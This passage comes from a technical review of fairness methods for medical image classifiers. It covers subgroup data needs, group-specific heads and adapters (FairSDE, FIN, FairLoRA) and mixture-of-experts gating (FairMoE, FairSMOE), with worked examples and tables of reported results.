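They illustrate the formula with a linear regression in which two groups share every slope but have different baselines. The excess error has a part proportional to 1/n_g, for the baseline, and a part of order d/n, for the shared slopes. With 100 features (d), 50 people in the group (n_g) and 10,000 people in total (n), these parts are roughly 0.02 and 0.01 times the noise variance. A model trained only on the group's data would have more coefficients to estimate than there are people in the group.

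Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, letting the exponents differ by group. For photographs of animals and vehicles, p was about 0.5, so halving a group's own term takes roughly four times as much data from that group. For skin lesions, p was 0.20 for patients aged 55 and over, so halving their term takes 32 times as much data. The fit also suggested that images of older patients helped the model with younger patients, but not the reverse.

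They warn against taking such estimates literally. In one of their experiments, they drew ten pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews, each split evenly between two genres. For each sample, they used the fitted formula to choose the mix of genres in a training set of 40,000 reviews that would minimise the higher of the two genres' error rates. The recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%, depending on the sample.

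The formula is more useful as a qualitative guide to data collection. If groups differ only in size, minimising the average error over the whole population requires small groups to supply more than their population share of the training data. With p = 0.5, a group that makes up 5% of the population should supply about 12% of the examples. A minority has little influence on training with a fixed dataset, but each new example from the minority reduces the average error more than one from the majority.

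They also found that adding the group attribute to the inputs could make performance degrade more sharply for groups with a very small share of the training data, probably because the model had too few examples to learn the group's own effect. A pooled model that takes the group as an input can therefore overfit a minority too. Outside data can also reduce performance. Of the 16,965 skin images, 7,401 came from a single study, and all of those were benign. Leaving them out of training raised the AUC on images from the other studies from 89.0% to 90.5%, contrary to the formula's assumption that more data never hurts.

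To test when a group's own data matter, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned image and text classifiers on datasets of fixed size and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. On chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether the fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. But on skin images, accuracy for images from one source was almost 10 points lower when the fine-tuning data included none from that source. The researchers also tried power laws like the one above and found the fits unstable.

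The distance between groups in the network's representation, measured among cases with the same label, was a better predictor of whether more data from a group would help than the other two measures tested. Those were the group's scarcity in the earlier training data and the model's initial accuracy on the group, and neither was reliable. If the distance is at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, two heads trained on different mixes of the groups can differ in accuracy for either group by at most 2ε plus the difference in the heads' overall accuracy. Demographic groups tended to lie closer together than groups defined by the type of image. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race made little difference, while balancing by X-ray view or procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by about 3 points.

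This weakens the case for demographic experts on such images, because groups that overlap in the representation can share a head with little loss in performance. It also suggests a risk in FairSDE, which deliberately pushes groups apart. If separation makes a group depend more on its own data, FairSDE should increase the number of examples each expert needs. Alloula and colleagues tested only the opposite change, adding a penalty that reduced the separation by about 13%. The already slight effect of the group's share then disappeared. They also caution that their groups were coarse. A model that is insensitive to the share of White patients may still need data from particular groups within the "non-White" category.

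### Combining attributes

Finer groups describe people better, but each added attribute multiplies the number of groups. Five attributes with three values each define 3⁵ = 243 groups. The table gives the bound of Dwork and colleagues for a classifier trained only on one group's data, with 10,000 people divided evenly among the groups and L = 17.5 as before.

| Attributes | Groups | People per group | Bound on excess loss |
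|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3,333 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 9 | 1,111 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 27 | 370 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 81 | 123 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 243 | 41 | 0.92 |

With 41 people, the bound is close to 1, the largest loss possible, so it guarantees almost nothing. If 10% of people have the disease, such a group contains about four positive cases. The group is also too small to check reliably whether its expert is better than the pooled model.

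Real groups differ in size, so the smallest have far less data than the average group. In a dataset of 10,000 people with five independent attributes, if the rarest value of each attribute covers 10% of people, the expected number of people with all five rare values is 10,000 × 0.1⁵, or 0.1. No training method can learn such a group's rule from its own data, so a designer has to borrow data from other groups, merge groups or generate synthetic examples.

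Partial pooling lets groups that share an attribute value borrow data from each other. Instead of 243 unrelated models, a designer can give every person a common model plus a departure for each of their attribute values. With one value of each attribute as the reference, this takes 10 sets of departures. Adding one for each pair of values, such as being both female and over 60, takes another 40. That makes 51 sets of coefficients, including the common model's. On average, 1,111 people share each pair of values. The model cannot represent a rule that applies only to people with three or more particular attributes, but with 41 people in each full combination, the designer would have little chance of learning such a rule anyway, unless its effect were very large.

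## How a group's representation and classifier are trained

The simplest way to build experts for images is to train one encoder for everybody and give each group its own linear head. With ResNet-18's 512 features, G groups and K classes, the heads have

G × (512K + K)

parameters, because each head needs 512 weights and one constant per class. The 2,052 parameters for two groups and two classes are about 0.02% of the network's 11 million or so.

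The majority group's data cannot directly update a minority group's head, but every example updates the encoder, so the majority still largely determines which details the encoder keeps.

A designer can fit the heads to the encoder of a finished pooled model, or train the encoder and heads together. The choice matters when two groups have opposite patterns, as in Ustun and colleagues' example. The patterns almost cancel out in the pooled data, so keeping the two features barely lowers the loss of a group-blind encoder. If the encoder drops them, heads added later cannot recover them. When the encoder and heads train together, each group's errors update the encoder through that group's head, so keeping the features lowers the loss.

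Tan and colleagues tested the first option by training separate heads on a pooled model's representations. On the skin images, the AUC for the worse-served age group was 73.7%, compared with 75.1% under the pooled model. The encoder may have discarded details needed to classify this group's images, or the new head may have overfitted.

### Comparing scores from different heads

To see the patients at highest risk first, a doctor needs to compare scores across groups. Separate training does not ensure that the scores are comparable, because no head's training loss penalizes ranking its own patients wrongly against another group's. The scores need to be calibrated, meaning that for each head, about 70% of the patients with a score of 70% have the disease.

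With plenty of data, the usual classification loss (cross-entropy) encourages calibrated probabilities. A head trained on a small group is more likely to be overconfident. For example, it might output twice the correct log-odds of disease, while the head for a larger group is well calibrated.

| Patient | True risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small group, patient 1 | 70% | 84% |
| Large group, patient 1 | 80% | 80% |
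| Small group, patient 2 | 20% | 6% |
| Large group, patient 2 | 10% | 10% |

Each head ranks its own patients correctly, but the combined ranking is wrong for both the high-risk pair and the low-risk pair. AUCs computed within each group do not show this error, so neither do worst-group performance and the performance gap. The overall AUC can show it because it also compares patients from different groups.

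A standard remedy, Platt scaling, replaces the log-odds s from group a's head with αₐs + βₐ. The designer fits αₐ and βₐ on held-out patients from that group. In the example, α = ½ and β = 0 would correct the small group's scores. If α is positive, patients in the group keep the same order. A small group may have too few positive cases to fit even two numbers well. The designer can then pull them towards values shared by all groups.

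Calibration also depends on accurate labels. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of breast density classification, warns against choosing a decision threshold using biased labels. Doing so can substantially affect one or all groups if the mislabelled group is a large majority or the groups are hard to tell apart.

Tan and colleagues describe no calibration step, although some of their overall AUCs combine scores from an expert and the pooled model. In one trial on glaucoma images, the combined AUC was 82.6%, between the two sexes' AUCs of 81.5% and 83.8%. Badly mismatched scores would probably have lowered the combined AUC. But this was an easy case, because each sex had roughly 1,000 training images and the two had similar rates of glaucoma.

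### How FairSDE separates the groups

FairSDE also uses one encoder and a linear head for each group, but it adds three terms to the training loss:

L = L_class + λ₁L_disc + λ₂L_virt + λ₃L_div.

L_class is the cross-entropy loss on each prediction, which is made by the head for the person's own group. The other terms arrange the representations by group and class, and the λs set their strength. The encoder never receives the group attribute, so it may place an image of an older patient whose skin looks young in the region for younger patients. The head for older patients will still classify that image.

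**The discriminator.** A small additional classifier, D, tries to predict the group from the representation. Its loss is

L_disc = −Σᵢ log D(f(xᵢ))ₐᵢ,

where D(f(xᵢ))ₐᵢ is the probability that D gives to person i's actual group. If that probability is 50%, the person adds 0.69 to the loss, and if it is 90%, only 0.11. Training adjusts both D and the encoder to reduce this loss, so the representation comes to reveal the group more clearly. The discriminator plays no part in the final prediction.

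**The centres.** FairSDE learns a point V(a, y) for every combination of group a and class y. For two age groups and two diagnoses, there are four such "virtual centres", each intended to represent the average of its group and class. Closeness is measured by cosine similarity,

d(V, f(x)) = V·f(x) / (‖V‖ ‖f(x)‖),

which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The loss is

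L_virt = −Σᵢ Σₐ log [ exp d(V(a, yᵢ), f(xᵢ)) / Σ_y exp d(V(a, y), f(xᵢ)) ].

Suppose an example has a similarity of 0.6 to one group's centre for the correct class and 0.1 to that group's centre for the other class. The fraction in brackets is then 0.62. Training increases this fraction by moving the example towards the correct centre and away from the wrong one.

The sum over a covers every group, so an older patient's malignant lesion is drawn towards the malignant centres of both age groups. The formula separates the classes but doesn't tie a centre to its own group, because both groups' centres are trained on the same examples in the same way.

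**The diversity loss.** The third term does link each centre to a group. For each example xᵢ, FairSDE randomly picks a partner xᵢ⁺ of the same group and class, and a contrasting example xᵢ⁻. The loss is

L_div = −Σᵢ log (Nᵢ / Mᵢ), with

Nᵢ = exp(f(xᵢ)·f(xᵢ⁺)) + exp d(V(aᵢ, yᵢ), f(xᵢ)),

Mᵢ = exp(f(xᵢ)·f(xᵢ⁻)) + Σ exp d(V(a, y), f(xᵢ)).

N is large when an example is close to its partner and its own centre. M is large when it is close to the contrasting example and the other centres in the sum. Reducing the loss should make each combination of group and class more compact and move it away from the others. However, the products f(xᵢ)·f(xᵢ⁺) and f(xᵢ)·f(xᵢ⁻) depend on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions. Once examples resemble their partners more than their contrasting examples, making all the representations longer can also reduce the loss.

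Tan and colleagues define M inconsistently. In their prose, M contains examples and centres that differ in class *or* group, but in their equation and algorithm it contains only those that differ in both. The table shows how each definition applies to a malignant lesion in an older patient.

| Compared with | Discriminator | Centre loss | Diversity loss in the equation | Diversity loss in the prose |
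|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, younger | Separates | Draws together | No direct effect | Separates |
| Benign, older | No direct effect | Separates | No direct effect | Separates |
| Benign, younger | Separates | Separates | Separates | Separates |

The first row matters most for a demographic expert because it covers the same disease in two groups. Only the discriminator directly separates the two groups in the equation, although the prose describes the diversity loss as doing so too.

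Each head learns to predict the label from its own group's examples. The paper's text describes training the heads after the representations, but the algorithm updates both in every batch. With joint training, a group's classification errors also affect the encoder, which helps the encoder keep features that matter for that group. If the heads are trained later, the encoder learns about the labels only from the centres and the paired examples.

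Tan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from scratch for 60 passes through the data, in batches of 256 images. They found that values of λ between 0.01 and 0.1 worked for most datasets. Small groups could cause a problem if the algorithm draws partners from the same batch. For example, if a group makes up 5% of the data and 10% of its members have the disease, a batch contains only 1.3 of the group's disease cases on average, so many of them will have no partner.

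### What separation adds when the group is known

FairSDE needs the group attribute to choose the head, so it is not obvious why the representation should also encode the group. Older patients all share the same age band, for example, so encoding it does not help the older group's head tell a malignant lesion from a benign one.

The encoder also cannot extract more information about a new patient's group than the image contains. In Jones and Glocker's tests, the group was harder to predict from skin images (AUCs of 0.72 for sex and 0.80 for age) than from chest X-rays. An encoder could memorise the groups of its training images, but this would not help it place new images in the right regions. Tan and colleagues encourage separation without requiring it. They report that the groups were separable in most of their datasets, but that perfect separation would be hard to achieve on the glaucoma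 images.

Any benefit must therefore come from how the network learns. Separation may reduce interference. If two groups activate different parts of the network, correcting an error for the majority changes the minority's representations less. But the network then learns less about each group from the other's data. Jones and Glocker saw a possible sign of this when they mislabelled some women's chest X-rays and accuracy also fell for men, whose labels were correct. They think the network had learned a separate rule for each sex, which left less data for learning the men's rule.

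The centres may instead help mainly by separating the classes, which could benefit every group even if the groups overlapped. Tan and colleagues' ablation study, which removes one part of the method at a time, gives some evidence on this. The table shows worst-group performance and the performance gap on chest X-rays (AUC, with sex as the group attribute) and on face images (accuracy).

| Version | X-rays: worst group | X-rays: gap | Faces: worst group | Faces: gap |
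|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 81.53% | 1.54 | 80.04% | 3.81 |
| FairSDE without centres | 81.55% | 1.51 | 80.69% | 3.43 |
| FairSDE without diversity loss | 81.73% | 1.48 | 82.05% | 4.62 |
| FairSDE without discriminator | 82.18% | 1.54 | 81.86% | 3.96 |
| Full FairSDE | 81.92% | 1.33 | 82.75% | 3.37 |

Tan and colleagues say the group attribute was gender in both cases, but the face results match their main results for race, so the pooled figures above are for race.

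Without the centres, the method still has a discriminator to separate the groups and a head for each group, but it loses most of its benefit. On the X-rays, it was essentially no better than the pooled model, and the selection step mostly fell back on that model. On the faces, worst-group accuracy rose by 0.65 points, about a quarter of the improvement from full FairSDE.

The discriminator's contribution is uncertain. Removing it raised the worst-group AUC on the X-rays from 81.92% to 82.18%, but widened the gap from 1.33 to 1.54 points. These two changes come from different sets of predictions, because Tan and colleagues use one rule to select models for worst-group performance and another to narrow the gap. The second rule appears to have selected the pooled model over the experts, because the gap and overall AUC are exactly those of the pooled model. The 0.26-point rise in worst-group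 AUC is also smaller than full FairSDE's standard deviation of 0.32 points over three runs. On the faces, removing the discriminator lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.89 points.

The version without the diversity loss suggests that class separation is important. It adds only the centre loss, which, as printed, treats all groups alike, but on the face images it achieved about two-thirds of the improvement from adding both losses. A more direct test would keep the separate heads but give each class one centre shared by all groups. If that worked as well as FairSDE, separating the groups would be unnecessary.

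### Removing group information instead

Many fairness methods try to make the groups' representations indistinguishable. Adversarial training, for example, uses a discriminator like FairSDE's but reverses its effect on the encoder. The discriminator tries to predict the group, while the encoder minimises

L_class − λL_disc,

so it benefits when the discriminator fails. A single head then classifies everyone.

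Jones and Glocker prove that removing group information from a representation cannot be both effective and harmless if the test data have the same distribution as the training data. They divide an image's features into those caused by the disease and those that identify the group. Removal is *effective* if an ordinary encoder would have kept some group information and the new one keeps none. It is *harmless* if the new representation predicts the label as well as the full image does.

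The argument assumes that an ordinary encoder, given unlimited data, keeps group features only if they add information about the label beyond what the disease features provide. Removing group features can therefore be effective only if they were useful in the training data, and harmless only if they are useless in the test data. These conditions cannot both hold if the training and test distributions are the same.

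By the same reasoning, unlimited data would make FairSDE's separation unnecessary, because the encoder would already have kept any useful group information. Both strategies make more sense as ways to deal with imperfect data or training.

Removing group information can help if the training data contain a bias that will be absent when doctors use the model. In one of Jones and Glocker's examples, a language model extracts disease labels from radiology reports, and the quality of the labels depends on the report's language. A network that can identify the language group may learn that group's labelling errors.

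When a disease is more common in one group, an encoder can't remove all information about group membership without also discarding some information about the disease. For example, if glaucoma is more common in one racial group, a representation that reveals glaucoma also gives a slight clue to the patient's race.

Methods that aim for equal outcomes do not necessarily remove group information. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, trained ResNet50 networks to predict attributes such as smiling from photographs of celebrities. They penalized differences between the groups' average predictions, aiming to give each group the same share of positive predictions. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to predict the group from the network's last layer.

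The researchers tested 72 pairs of target and group attributes at 12 penalty strengths. In 71 pairs, a stronger penalty tended to make the group easier to predict, and 62 of these relationships were statistically significant. When the target was "attractive" and the groups were men and women, the accuracy of predicting sex rose by more than 8 points, to 98%.

The penalty has this effect because a network can equalise the groups' outcomes by identifying the group and adjusting its scores. Lohaus and colleagues imitated this with a second head. If s(x) is the ordinary score and g(x) is the output of a head that predicts the group, the adjusted score is

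F(x) = s(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂.

Both heads are linear, so they can be merged into one. A network with no group input and a single head can therefore behave much as if it had a separate decision threshold for each group. Replacing g(x) with the typical value for the other group changed up to 30% of decisions, while retraining the network from a different random start changed about 7%.

Accuracy generally fell as outcomes became more equal, so the study does not show that separation improves accuracy. Its results cover penalties on outcomes and a method that changes the training labels. Lohaus and colleagues do not expect these results to apply to methods designed to remove group information.

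### Normalising each group's features

Fair identity normalization (FIN) changes the scale of the features for each group and keeps a shared linear head. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Harvard Glaucoma Fairness*, introduced it along with a dataset of eye scans from 3,300 patients. If zⱼ is the j-th number in the representation, FIN replaces it with

ẑⱼ = (zⱼ − μₐⱼ) / σₐⱼ,

where μ and σ are learned separately for each group a. A shared head with weights wⱼ and constant b then gives the score

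Σⱼ (wⱼ/σₐⱼ)zⱼ + b − Σⱼ wⱼμₐⱼ/σₐⱼ.

FIN is therefore equivalent to giving each group a restricted linear head. The values of μ only add a constant to the group's scores, while the values of σ change the weights. Luo and colleagues keep σ positive, so FIN can make a feature more important in one group than in another but cannot reverse its effect on the score. It would fail on Dwork and colleagues' example, in which the same feature predicts opposite outcomes in two groups.

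The full method mixes the normalised and original features as (1 − m)ẑ + mz. If m is 1, every group has the same head, and if m is 0, normalisation has its full effect. Intermediate values are therefore a form of partial pooling.

On the eye scans, FIN raised the AUC for Black patients from 79.5% to 82.2%, averaged over five runs. The AUCs for Asian and White patients stayed at about 88% and 86%. Adding a constant to every score in a group cannot change that group's AUC, so the improvement must have come from the new weights or from changes in how the encoder learned. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2025) reported a larger improvement for Black patients, from 77% to 82%, in *Equitable artificial intelligence for glaucoma screening with fair identity normalization*.

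FIN has not worked as well in all tests. Tan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on the 2023 dataset and found that FIN lowered the AUC for the worst-served racial group from 78.1% to 76.5%. It is unclear why the results differ, but the cause could be the networks or how each team tuned them.

### Group-specific updates to pretrained models

Designers increasingly start with a large pretrained model instead of training a network from scratch. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the model's original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a small correction:

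W = W₀ + UV.

A 768 × 768 matrix W₀ has 589,824 weights. With a rank of 12, U is 768 × 12 and V is 12 × 768, so the correction has only 18,432 weights. This kind of add-on is called an adapter.

An adapter shared by all groups can favour the majority for the same reason as any other pooled model. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) discusses this for data in which 90.3% of patients were non-Hispanic and 4.3% were Hispanic. One of its methods keeps a shared adapter but adds a penalty on the accuracy gap between groups. Training then pushes the probability of the correct label up for the worst-served group and down for the best-served group. This can narrow the gap partly by reducing accuracy for the best-served group.

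Another option is to reduce the adapter's reliance on group information. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (Kamalaruban and Burrell, 2025) compares three ways of doing this without showing the model's developers people's group labels. An orthogonality loss consistently reduced bias while maintaining or improving performance. Adversarial training reduced some measures of bias in some cases, and "unlearning" the sensitive attribute had no clear benefit. The orthogonality loss's success doesn't contradict Jones and Glocker's proof, because the proof assumes unlimited data and complete removal of group information.

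Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *FairFedMed*, instead give each group its own version of the correction. Their method, FairLoRA, uses

W = W₀ + U Sₐ V,

where U and V are shared and Sₐ belongs to group a. Sₐ is a diagonal matrix that sets the strength of each of the 12 directions of change defined by U and V. Each extra group therefore adds only 12 numbers per weight matrix, compared with 18,432 for a separate adapter. An example from group a updates U, V and Sₐ, but leaves the other groups' values unchanged.

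Unlike FairSDE, FairLoRA applies a different function to each group, so the same image can have a different representation depending on the patient's recorded race. These group-specific functions can act inside the encoder, before it discards details that a separate head would need. However, FairLoRA has no separate heads, so it meets only half of the definition of a demographic expert used here. It builds on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, and makes its diagnosis by comparing the image with a word such as "Glaucoma".

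The starting values of Sₐ affect the results. Li and colleagues used the same values for every group in the first half of Sₐ and a different pattern for each group in the second half. With this arrangement, the AUC on retinal photographs stayed at about 79% during training. When all groups started with identical values, the AUC peaked at 79.5% and then fell to 77.5%.

FairLoRA had a higher overall AUC than both ordinary LoRA and a version that used the same S for all groups, but it performed worse for some patients than other methods did. Li and colleagues divided data from 16,681 eye patients among three simulated hospitals, which trained a model together without sharing their images. The table compares FairLoRA with FedHEAL, a method that updates the full network, on retinal photographs at two of the sites.

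| Site and group | FedHEAL AUC | FairLoRA AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Site 2, Black patients | 79.6% | 72.7% |
| Site 2, White patients | 71.5% | 81.2% |
| Site 3, Black patients | 76.3% | 71.0% |
| Site 3, White patients | 68.2% | 78.8% |

White patients made up 77% of the dataset, so their improvement outweighed the decline for Black patients in the overall score. The methods also differ in which parts of the network they train, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of group-specific values.

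Another test suggests that this effect may be small. Li and colleagues replaced each patient's Sₐ with an average of all the groups' values, weighted by each group's share of the population. On three-dimensional eye scans, the overall AUC fell from 83.3% to 82.8%. For Black patients it fell from 78.9% to 78.7%, even though the average mostly reflected the values learned for White patients. Much of FairLoRA's advantage over other methods on these scans therefore probably came from adapting the pretrained model to medical images, which a shared adapter can also do.

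## Mixture-of-experts networks that assign inputs to experts

With separate heads or FairLoRA, a patient's recorded group determines which parameters apply. In a mixture of experts, a gate determines this and can learn to do so from data. As in the fifth design listed earlier, the output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, y = Σₑ πₑ Eₑ(x), where the gate's weights πₑ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The design dates from 1991. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) made it practical for very large models by running only a few of up to several thousand experts on each input. The aim was to add parameters without adding much computation, and it was unrelated to demographic groups.

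### One input's path through the network

Suppose an encoder has turned a photograph of a skin lesion into 512 numbers, and the network has four experts.

1. The gate multiplies the 512 numbers by a 512 × 4 matrix of learned weights. This gives each expert a score, say 2, 1, 0 and −1.
2. It keeps the two highest scores. Experts 3 and 4 do no work on this image.
3. It turns the remaining scores into weights with a softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by their sum. The weights are 0.73 and 0.27.
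4. Experts 1 and 2 each estimate the log-odds that the lesion is malignant, say 1.2 and −0.4.
5. The weighted sum is 0.77, which corresponds to a probability of 68%.

Shazeer and colleagues also add random noise to the scores before step 2, which helps to spread the work among the experts.

Training adjusts the experts and the gate together. If the lesion is malignant, the loss falls as y rises. A small increase in expert e's output raises y by πₑ times as much, so expert 1 receives a correction 2.7 times as large as expert 2's. A small increase in expert e's score changes y at the rate πₑ(Eₑ − y), which is 0.31 for expert 1 and −0.31 for expert 2. The gate therefore shifts weight towards the expert with the better output.

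Because the weights add up to 1, the result always lies between the lowest and the highest expert output. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) uses this property to keep predictions within bounds when blending a fixed, accurate model with a simpler one trained to reduce disparities. This property also limits what a gate can do for a badly served group, because if every expert underestimates that group's risk, the mixture will too.

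### What the gate is allowed to see

| Gate | Weight of expert e | Group needed at prediction time? | Data that train expert e |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group label decides | 1 if e = a, otherwise 0 | Yes | Group e only |
| The gate sees the input and the label | πₑ(x, a) | Yes | Any group, in varying shares |
| The gate sees only the input | πₑ(x) | No | Any group, in varying shares |

The first row describes decoupled classifiers. When the only non-zero weight belongs to the person's own group, the sum reduces to Eₐ(x), and the gate needs no training. *Hard Mixtures of Experts for Large Scale Weakly Supervised Vision* (2017) uses the term "hard" for any mixture in which the gate picks a single expert. Its gate chooses the expert based on where an image falls in the representation space of a previously trained network. Decoupled classifiers are a hard mixture in which the gate uses the group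 label instead of the image to choose the expert.

The second row describes the design that DuetMoE inherited from dMoE, a method presented in *Distribution-aware Fairness Learning in Medical Image Segmentation From A Control-Theoretic Perspective* (Oh, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Each group has its own gate, which picks two of eight shared experts for each patch of an image. A small group's data only have to train its gate, because the experts are trained on data from all groups.

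Tian and colleagues compared a network without a mixture of experts, one with an ordinary mixture and one with dMoE's gates. The networks outlined the area to irradiate on CT scans of 275 men with prostate cancer, grouped by tumour stage. The table gives the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted outline and the doctor's, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Tumour stage | Patients | No mixture | Gate sees only the image | Gate chosen by stage |
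|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 11 | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.718 |
| T2 | 129 | 0.570 | 0.543 | 0.586 |
| T3 | 114 | 0.659 | 0.674 | 0.693 |
| T4 | 21 | 0.656 | 0.708 | 0.778 |
| All | 275 | 0.610 | 0.608 | 0.650 |

The ordinary mixture did not improve the outlines overall and made them worse for stage T2. The gates chosen by label improved the outlines for every stage, most of all for the smallest groups, although 11 patients is a very small sample.

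The gains were much smaller when the groups were demographic. Oh and colleagues chose gates by group label. On eye images grouped by race, this raised the Dice score for the rim of the optic nerve from 0.804 to 0.813 overall, and from 0.763 to 0.776 for Black patients. On skin lesions grouped by age, the overall score rose from 0.882 to 0.884, but the scores for the two youngest groups fell slightly.

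A likely reason is that the tumour stage provides information about the correct answer that is hard to see on the scan. Doctors tend to irradiate a larger area at later stages, so the relationship between the scan and the correct answer differs between stages. Race probably provides little information about where the edge of an optic nerve lies. If this is right, much of the benefit on the CT scans came from knowing the stage, and a network that received it as an ordinary input might have done as well without separate gates.

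If the gate receives only the input, the whole network is group-blind at prediction time, even if training used group labels. The network would therefore do no better than any other group-blind classifier in Ustun and colleagues' example of two groups with opposite patterns.

*FEAMOE* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2023) is an early fairness method of this kind. Its experts are logistic regressions. Training starts with one expert and adds another as new data arrive, every 4,000 records on a dataset of adult incomes. The penalties for unequal treatment of men and women increase slightly with each addition. On US mortgage applications from 2016 and 2017, FEAMOE stayed more accurate and less biased than neural networks that received the same updates. But none of its experts is dedicated to a particular group. One of its penalties also applies to each favourable decision for the privileged group,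 so the method aims at parity and could violate the no-harm condition.

### FairMoE: experts loosely tied to groups

*Incorporating Rather Than Eliminating* (Xu, Duan et al., 2025) presents FairMoE, a method that uses group labels to train its gates but not to run them. FairMoE replaces the convolutional layers of an image network with mixtures of experts. Each mixture has one expert per group and its own small gate, so an image can pass through one group's expert in an early layer and another group's in a later one.

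An extra loss term, −0.01 × I(C; E) for each layer, weakly encourages the gate to use different experts for different groups, though it can still send an image to another expert. I(C; E) is the mutual information between a person's group and the expert that the gate chooses. It is zero if every group uses the experts in the same proportions and highest if each group always has its own expert. With two groups it is at most 0.69, so the term can lower the loss by no more than 0.007 per layer.

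The gate then picks an expert at random, with probability

P(Eₖ | x) = (sₖ/Nₖ) / Σⱼ (sⱼ/Nⱼ),

where sₖ is the gate's confidence that the image belongs to group k, and Nₖ is that group's size. Xu and colleagues want borderline cases to train both experts. If the groups divide at age 55, for example, patients of 54 and 56 have much in common, and a strict division would keep each of them from informing the other's expert.

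Dividing by Nₖ keeps the larger group's expert from receiving nearly all the images, but when group sizes are very unequal, it can send most of the majority's images to the minority's expert. With a 95:5 split, an image that the gate considers 90% likely to come from the majority still goes to the minority's expert 68% of the time. If the gate gave every image a 90% probability of belonging to its true group, the minority's expert would train on about 13 majority images for each one from its own group. The extra images might be useful, but the expert would hardly be specialized for the minority. In the skin-tone data that Xu and colleagues used, the ratio was only about 2:1.

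The Fitzpatrick-17k dataset contains 16,577 images of 114 skin conditions, and the researchers grouped the images into lighter and darker skin. A second dataset, ISIC 2019, has 25,331 images in eight diagnostic categories, which they grouped by patient age, with the split at 55. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's diagnoses that are correct with the share of cases it finds.

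| Group | Pooled network | Shared encoder, separate heads | FairMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | 0.490 | 0.492 | 0.522 |
| Lighter skin | 0.449 | 0.459 | 0.486 |
| 55 or younger | 0.687 | 0.689 | 0.725 |
| Over 55 | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.788 |

All four groups did better with FairMoE than with the pooled network, so FairMoE met the no-harm condition on this measure. The gap narrowed from 0.041 to 0.036 for skin tone and from 0.080 to 0.063 for age. Separate heads helped much less, which suggests that the gains came from the extra experts inside the encoder. When Xu and colleagues added mixture layers one at a time, starting from the last, performance rose gradually, and the deeper layers contributed most.

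The routing only partly followed the groups. The network tended to send images of lighter skin to their own expert from the first layer. It sent images of darker skin to no particular expert in the early layers, but tended to send them to their own in later layers.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from linking experts to groups. Two experts per layer roughly double the number of parameters, and a reviewer of the paper pointed out that a larger ordinary network, or a mixture with no link to groups, might have improved as much. Xu and colleagues replied that only one expert runs on each input, so predictions take about as much computation as before. That doesn't rule out the extra parameters as the reason for the improvement, and the conference's rules kept them from adding experiments. The reviewer also noted, and Xu and colleagues accepted, that F1 depends on how common a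 disease is, which makes the gaps between groups hard to interpret. This objection doesn't affect comparisons within a group, which the no-harm condition relies on.

### FairSMOE: several attributes as several tasks

FairMoE needs an expert for every group, so the number of experts multiplies when a designer considers several attributes at once. In the ISIC 2019 data, two sexes, five age bands and nine body sites make 90 combinations. *FairSMOE* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) instead treats each attribute as a separate task, and all the tasks share one pool of experts. The network then has to handle only 2 + 5 + 9 = 16 categories.

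The first experiment tested an ordinary mixture of experts in the last block of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of patches. The gate sent inputs to roughly the same few experts for every attribute, and adding experts made the imbalance worse. Performance was fairly even between the sexes but less even across age bands and body sites.

FairSMOE changes both the gate and the experts. In the gate, small classifiers predict each attribute, and a "confusion" loss trains their input features to make this prediction impossible. Each expert specialises in a set of attributes, with one loss term for its assigned attributes and another for the rest. The method also adds experts for an attribute as long as its fairness score does not get worse, and removes some if the validation loss rises.

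This raised a small transformer's accuracy on the ISIC 2019 skin images from 74.5% with the ordinary mixture to 77.3%. A score for how evenly the model performs across groups, combined over the three attributes, rose from 0.773 to 0.801. On celebrity photographs, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 86.0%. The new gate alone and the new management of experts alone each gave a little over half of the accuracy gain on the skin images.

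The ordinary mixture was a weak baseline, because Yang and colleagues ran it without the noise and balancing loss that engineers normally add to spread inputs across the experts. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting an imbalance that these additions would also have reduced. The main results also combine the groups into summary scores, so one group could have lost accuracy while the average rose.

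### How gates fail

Shazeer and colleagues had already described the imbalance that Yang and colleagues saw. They found that a gate tends to keep giving large weights to the same few experts. An expert with a large weight receives larger corrections, so it improves faster and the gate then gives it even more weight. To counter this, they add up the weight that each expert receives over a batch and penalise the variance of these totals divided by their squared mean. This ratio is 1.14 if four experts receive totals of 70, 20, 5 and 5, and zero if each receives 25.

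Equal use can be the wrong target for demographic experts. If one of two experts serves a group that makes up 5% of the data, the right totals are 95 and 5 for every 100 inputs. The ratio of the totals' variance to their squared mean is then 0.81, and training can reduce it only by sending majority cases to the minority's expert.

Using the experts equally also doesn't ensure that each input reaches a suitable one. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) compared the routes that trained language models used with alternatives that required the same amount of computation. Ordinary training computes the loss only for the route taken, and the balancing loss depends only on totals, so the gate never learns that another route would have suited a particular word better. The routes were poor mainly for difficult words. If difficult medical images are also routed poorly, a group with many difficult cases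 could be affected even when every measure of balance looks normal.

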